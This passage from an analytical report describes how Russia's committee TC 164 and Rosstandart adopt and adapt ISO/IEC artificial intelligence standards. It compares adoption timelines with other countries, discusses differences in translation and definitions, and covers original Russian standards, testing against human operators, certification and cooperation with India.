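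The other three are parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71484.1-2024* (2024) gives an overview and defines terms. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71484.2-2024* (2024) covers data quality measures and how to report them. GOST R 71484.3-2024 sets requirements for managing data quality but does not prescribe detailed methods. The first part also refers to GOST R 71484.4-2024, which is evidently the Russian version of part 4. Its approval date is unknown.

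The catalogue record for part 1 contains errors that may mislead people searching for it. Its full designation gives the Russian number of part 3 and misprints the international number as "52591", though another field correctly identifies the source as ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024.

TC 164 adopted this series quickly because it prepared the Russian texts while SC 42 was finishing the originals. At a TC 164 seminar on 26 June 2024, Andrey Khramtsovsky of the Institute of the Information Society (IIS) reported on both the international draft of part 1 and its adoption as a "modified" GOST R, according to the institute's *IIS experts took part in the meeting of the Scientific Seminar* (2024). The international standard came out in July 2024.

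The timing was even closer for Part 2, whose Russian version Rosstandart approved a week before ISO (2024) published the international standard on 4 November 2024. The international vote on the final draft ran from 3 July to 28 August, according to the draft's cover (ISO, 2024). Given the 60-day comment period, Rosstandart must have posted the notice by 29 August and probably earlier, so the Russian draft was probably open for comment before the international vote ended.

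This was less risky than adopting a committee draft, because ISO normally allows only editorial corrections after the final vote. The Russian edition is dated 4 December, a month after the international publication, so the developers also had time to check for late corrections.

Russia adopted the vocabulary and the data quality measures on the same day, which was 27 months after the ISO/IEC vocabulary was published and a week before the ISO/IEC data quality measures were. The lag therefore depends heavily on when TC 164 started work on a text, so it is a poor measure of how fast the Russian procedure runs.

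### Russia's pace compared with other countries

Russia was slow to adopt the vocabulary but adopted some recent standards faster than Europe or Japan did. A dash in the table means no date is available for comparison.

| International standard | Russia | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22989, terminology (July 2022) | October 2024 | June 2023 | August 2023 |
| 23894, risk management (February 2023) | No known version | 2024 | – |
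| 42001, management system (December 2023) | Date unknown | 2026 | August 2025 |
| 5259-1, data quality terms (July 2024) | October 2024 | June 2025 (British edition) | – |
| 42005, impact assessment (May 2025) | January–March 2026 | – | August 2026 |

Europe adopted the vocabulary standard 11 months after publication and Japan adopted it after 13. Russia took more than twice as long as either. Europe also adopted the risk guidance (ISO, 2024), as did Azerbaijan, whose standards institute, AZSTAND, issued it as *AZS ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024).

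A single European date for the management standard can mislead, because some countries acted much earlier than others. The European version became valid in Estonia only on 1 April 2026, according to EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body. Britain already had its own edition, and the European version has no technical differences from it, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). Slovakia issued the English text as a national standard in April 2024, in ÚNMS SR's *STN ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), and a Slovak translation in November.

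Translation explains part of the difference in speed between countries. India did not need a translation and issued an identical version with a national foreword, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), by July 2024. The Slovak translation appeared 11 months after the international publication, and the Japanese version, JSA's *JIS Q 42001:2025* (2025), appeared after 20. Azerbaijan adopted the standard after 19 months, according to Novruz's *Azerbaijan adopts new state standard on artificial intelligence systems* (2025). If Rosstandart did approve the Russian version in October 2024, Russia was slower than India but much faster than Japan.

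Russia was more clearly ahead in adopting the standards on data quality and impact assessment. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025), on data quality, appeared on 30 June 2025, eight months after Rosstandart approved the Russian text. The Japanese standard on impact assessment, JSA's *JIS Q 42005:2026* (2026), dates from 20 August 2026, more than three months after the Russian one came into force.

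## Where the Russian standards differ

Most of the Russian versions from 2023 and 2024 are modified texts, so their wording may differ from the ISO/IEC originals. The catalogue records show that developers added references to Russian standards, but not whether they changed any definitions. That information belongs in each standard's foreword and annexes, which the catalogue omits.

### Changes to the references

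The clearest change is in the life cycle standard, GOST R 71539-2024. According to its catalogue record, it takes some AI-specific processes from GOST R 71476, the Russian vocabulary. The source text, ISO/IEC 5338, was published in 2023, before Rosstandart approved the vocabulary in October 2024, so the Russian developers must have added this reference.

Two other modified standards follow the same pattern. Rosstandart's record for the knowledge engineering standard lists the Russian vocabulary as the only normative reference. The record for the first data quality standard lists seven references, all to Russian standards, including the vocabulary and one on information security management.

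Because of these references, a change to a definition in the vocabulary would also apply in the life cycle and knowledge engineering standards. If the vocabulary's developers narrowed the definition of an AI system, for example, a company that compared only the other two standards with their originals could miss the difference.

The Russian vocabulary shows little sign of large cuts. Its catalogue record lists 62 pages, and the Irish standards shop lists 60 for the original. Both texts apply to organisations of any type. However, page counts also depend on translation and layout, and a changed definition may take up only a line.

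### Two definitions of AI

SC 42's vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people set. The definition requires no minimum level of performance.

Russia's national AI strategy has a more demanding definition of AI. The Russian President's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, in specific tasks, achieve results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. The set includes computing and communications infrastructure as well as software.

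A program that predicts bus delays much less accurately than an experienced dispatcher is an AI system under the international definition, but it would not count as AI on a literal reading of the 2019 strategy.

The strategy's definition applies only for the purposes of the strategy, so TC 164 does not have to use the same words. But TC 164 must check that a draft's terminology agrees with Russian law, which could give the draft's developers a reason to adapt the international definition. Finding out whether they did requires checking the text of GOST R 71476-2024.

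Both sources are also changing. A February 2024 decree added definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence model" and "large generative models" to the strategy, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. SC 42 is preparing an amendment on generative AI for its vocabulary, due for publication in March 2027 according to the European catalogue entry for the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). Since the Russian vocabulary builds on the 2022 edition, TC 164 will have to decide whether to adopt the amendment.

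TC 164 has also drafted its own vocabularies. Yakov Shpunt's undated article *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии* describes ten drafts under committee review, three of them on basic terms. Their subjects include "cognitive information technologies" and decision support systems.

### "Bias" and "trustworthiness"

Russian has two common words for "bias". Statisticians use one of them, *смещенность* (literally "displacement"), for estimates that are systematically too high or too low. The Moscow State University (МГУ) slides of March 2024 reproduce an annex headed "Примеры смещенности" ("Examples of bias"), probably from PNST 839, the preliminary standard on bias. The other word, *предвзятость*, is closer to "prejudice". The Russian text of the 2019 strategy uses a related adjective in its passage on a computer's need for representative data to find an unbiased solution.

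If a lending model approves fewer applicants from one region, calling this *смещенность* suggests a measurable shift in the results, whatever its cause, while calling it *предвзятость* suggests unfairness. ISO/IEC define bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair, so *смещенность* is the closer match, but a reader without statistical training may not connect it with discrimination.

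"Trustworthiness" is harder to translate. English distinguishes trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, the quality that makes a system deserve it. TC 164's 2019 slides translate the name of SC 42's trustworthiness group with *доверенность*, which in everyday Russian means a power of attorney. Elsewhere they use *доверие*, or "trust". TC 164 avoided the problem by naming its own group "Quality of AI systems", and one slide equates "high-quality" and "trusted" systems.

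The definitions of trustworthiness also differ in substance. SC 42 defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and those expectations may concern privacy or openness as much as accuracy. TC 164's 2019 definition instead specified the expectations in advance, as levels of performance and safety. A diagnostic system that nobody could explain might therefore satisfy the Russian definition by doing well in tests, even though a hospital that expected explanations could still call it untrustworthy under the international one.

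### Possible reasons for the changes

Russian reference standards are the best-supported explanation for the modified form. Once the life cycle standard refers to a modified vocabulary instead of the original, its own requirements may change. But this doesn't explain the vocabulary's own modifications, since its only listed reference is the Russian version of an international standard on IT services.

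Russian drafting rules and copyright terms do not rule out identical adoption. The Institute of the Information Society prepared an identical text of the machine learning framework in 2023. According to www1.ru, Russia introduced an identical version of the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in January 2025, which is the best available date for when the standard took effect.

The same two examples count against a political explanation. Both came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Russia's position in ISO and IEC since then has evidently not prevented identical adoptions. Neither Rosstandart nor TC 164 is known to have blamed copyright or international relations for the modified texts.

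The Irish standards shop lists the Japanese, Brazilian, Indian, Australian and several European versions of the vocabulary as identical to the international standard. The Russian developers therefore probably chose the modified form for reasons specific to Russia or to the project.

### Standards written in Russia

TC 164 began writing its own general standards before SC 42 had finished its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The 2019 slides include plans for a document on classification and another on ensuring trust, both assigned to a certification research institute and due in December 2020. These evidently became GOST R 59277-2020, on classifying AI systems, and GOST R 59276-2020, on ensuring trust in them. Both came at least 18 months before the ISO/IEC standard.

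Later Russian standards rely on these two. For example, the МГУ slides describe a Moscow diagnostics centre's draft on the ethics of AI in health care, which refers to both. The draft requires developers of systems intended for medical staff to involve specialists from the relevant field in development.

Many of the Russian standards apply to a single industry. Among Rosstandart's 2024 standards, *ГОСТ Р 71671-2024* covers systems that help doctors make decisions, *ГОСТ Р 71598-2024* sets out general provisions for AI in water transport, and *ГОСТ Р 71538-2024* sets requirements for algorithms that assess the condition of roads.

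Some original Russian standards also bring the adopted texts into everyday use. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71752-2024* (2024) covers the technical specification for an AI project, the document in which a customer describes the work it wants and how it will accept the result. The catalogue record shows no ISO/IEC source, but it lists the Russian versions of the vocabulary, life cycle, knowledge engineering and data quality standards as references. A buyer who follows the standard would therefore encounter SC 42's concepts in their Russian form, perhaps without reading an ISO/IEC document.

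In June 2026 Rosstandart announced a standard for toys that use AI, which took effect on 1 September. It covers toys for children aged 1 to 14, including talking dolls, robots and game consoles, according to РАПСИ's *В России появился первый ГОСТ для игрушек с искусственным интеллектом* (2026). It does not cover general-purpose software or therapeutic devices.

Testers previously assessed AI toys as ordinary electronic toys and looked mainly at physical safety. The new Russian standard keeps the physical, mechanical and fire requirements and adds rules for what the toys say and how they handle data. It prohibits scenarios that could cause fear, anxiety, aggression or excessive attachment. Manufacturers must collect as little data as possible, obtain parents' consent and limit the transfer of data to third parties.

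Rosstandart said the Russian standard for AI toys has no international counterpart, according to www1.ru's *AI in a Child's Hands*. The claim is most plausible for the rules on a toy's conversation and emotional effects, since the physical requirements are traditional. The standard is voluntary by default, like most national standards.

### Comparing AI with a human operator

Sergey Garbuk, TC 164's chairman, proposed a way to test AI systems at the committee's first meeting in 2019. According to the ТК 164 slides, a qualified human operator and the AI system would process the same test data. Evaluators would measure both sets of results and use the operator's to help set the quality requirements. A system that met them would receive a certificate.

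Garbuk contrasted this with building trust mainly through the development process. His example was a 2018 IBM proposal that suppliers publish declarations of conformity for their AI products, covering properties such as transparency and robustness. A buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's process may find a test result more useful, but the result applies only to conditions that the test data represent.

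According to the same slides, American practice also includes industry standards that compare AI systems with a set threshold, which can reflect human ability.

Garbuk also limited the comparison to systems that replace an operator in tasks that a qualified person can already do well, usually with data that people can see or hear. Evaluators need another threshold for systems that process data people handle poorly, such as measurements with thousands of variables.

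Another difficulty is choosing which human to compare the system with. Vladimir Krylov, a consultant at the software company Artezio, raised this in Shpunt's article on seven drafts for medical AI. He said the average doctor diagnoses cancer correctly in about 75% of cases, while elite clinics can reach 97%. A system that scores 85% would be an improvement in many hospitals but worse than current practice in the best ones. Who counts as a "qualified operator" is therefore a policy choice that can decide whether a system passes.

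Krylov complained that the medical drafts contained no method for comparing AI with people, even though the chairman had made this comparison central to the programme. He also thought the drafts were becoming outdated, because they assumed that developers train each model separately on labelled examples. Many systems instead start from a model already trained on a huge body of general data. Roman Titov of CrossTech Solutions Group was less concerned. He expected existing standards to cover some new algorithms and thought only fundamentally new ones would require additions.

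### The share of adopted texts

Measurement was the largest part of TC 164's publicly funded drafting in 2022, according to the Institute of the Information Society.

| Type of draft, 2022 | Number | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring quality with test data sets | 22 | 48% |
| Original documents | 17 | 37% |
| Based on international standards | 7 | 15% |

Members paid for another eight drafts themselves, but the institute does not divide those by origin.

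The latest known count of approved documents is 76, from the МГУ slides of March 2024. More than 40 of them applied to particular industries, including 11 on clinical medicine, ten on education, eight on transport and seven on remote sensing of the Earth.

The eight preliminary standards of 2023 based on SC 42 texts made up about 11% of the Russian collection. The full share of adopted texts was probably higher, because TC 164 had earlier worked on big data standards from SC 42. But SC 42 had published only 25 standards by then, so even if TC 164 had adopted all of them, they would have made up only a third of the collection.

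At least six more SC 42 texts became Russian standards in October 2024, but Rosstandart also approved original standards that year, so the current share of adopted texts is uncertain. Growth is also hard to measure. The Institute of the Information Society counted 68 AI standards at the end of 2022, and the total in March 2024 was only 76, yet Rosstandart approved at least 11 preliminary standards in November and December 2023 alone. Either some documents lapsed or the two counts cover different kinds of documents.

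### Certification in practice

Yandex's July 2025 certificate was for ISO/IEC 42001 itself, not the Russian version, GOST R ISO/IEC 42001. As of early December 2026, no company is publicly known to hold a certificate for the Russian version.

If the two texts are identical, an auditor would check the same requirements for either certificate, but the certificates differ in who recognises them. Denis Kuskov, head of the research firm TelecomDaily, told Russian media that international compliance interests investors, partners and customers, particularly in "friendly countries", according to www1.ru. A Russian certificate might suit domestic procurement but would probably mean less to foreign customers.

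TÜV AUSTRIA, Yandex's auditor, estimated that companies worldwide held no more than 50 such certificates at the time. The Russian telecoms company Rostelecom had none and was developing internal standards instead.

### Work with SC 42, India and BRICS

Russian experts have continued to take part in SC 42's drafting. In 2022 they worked on 23 international drafts, with the involvement of three universities, the Institute of the Information Society, and the Institute of Philosophy and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Ural branch. By March 2024, people around TC 164 were also following SC 42's projects on human oversight and ethical concerns. In his Moscow State University slides, Andrey Ignatyev proposes closer cooperation between research centres to strengthen Russia's position in international standardisation.

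TC 164 is also trying to turn its testing methods into international standards. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration and RUSSOFT, an association of software developers. They later published white papers on assessing AI in health care and agriculture, according to HSE University. The papers list AI tasks and products in Russia and India, relevant standards, and agreed approaches to ethics.

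The next planned step was a pilot project to develop quality measures, including comparison with a human operator. Its organisers wanted the results to lead to common Russian and Indian testing standards. They planned to present the first results in summer 2024, when Russia was to chair a meeting of the heads of the BRICS countries' standards bodies. After the pilot, they intended to set up a joint testing laboratory and promote the methods in ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

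TC 164 is working with neighbouring states on the interstate committee's life cycle standard, which is based on an international text. The Indian project instead starts from Garbuk's testing method, which Russia would then offer to the international bodies.
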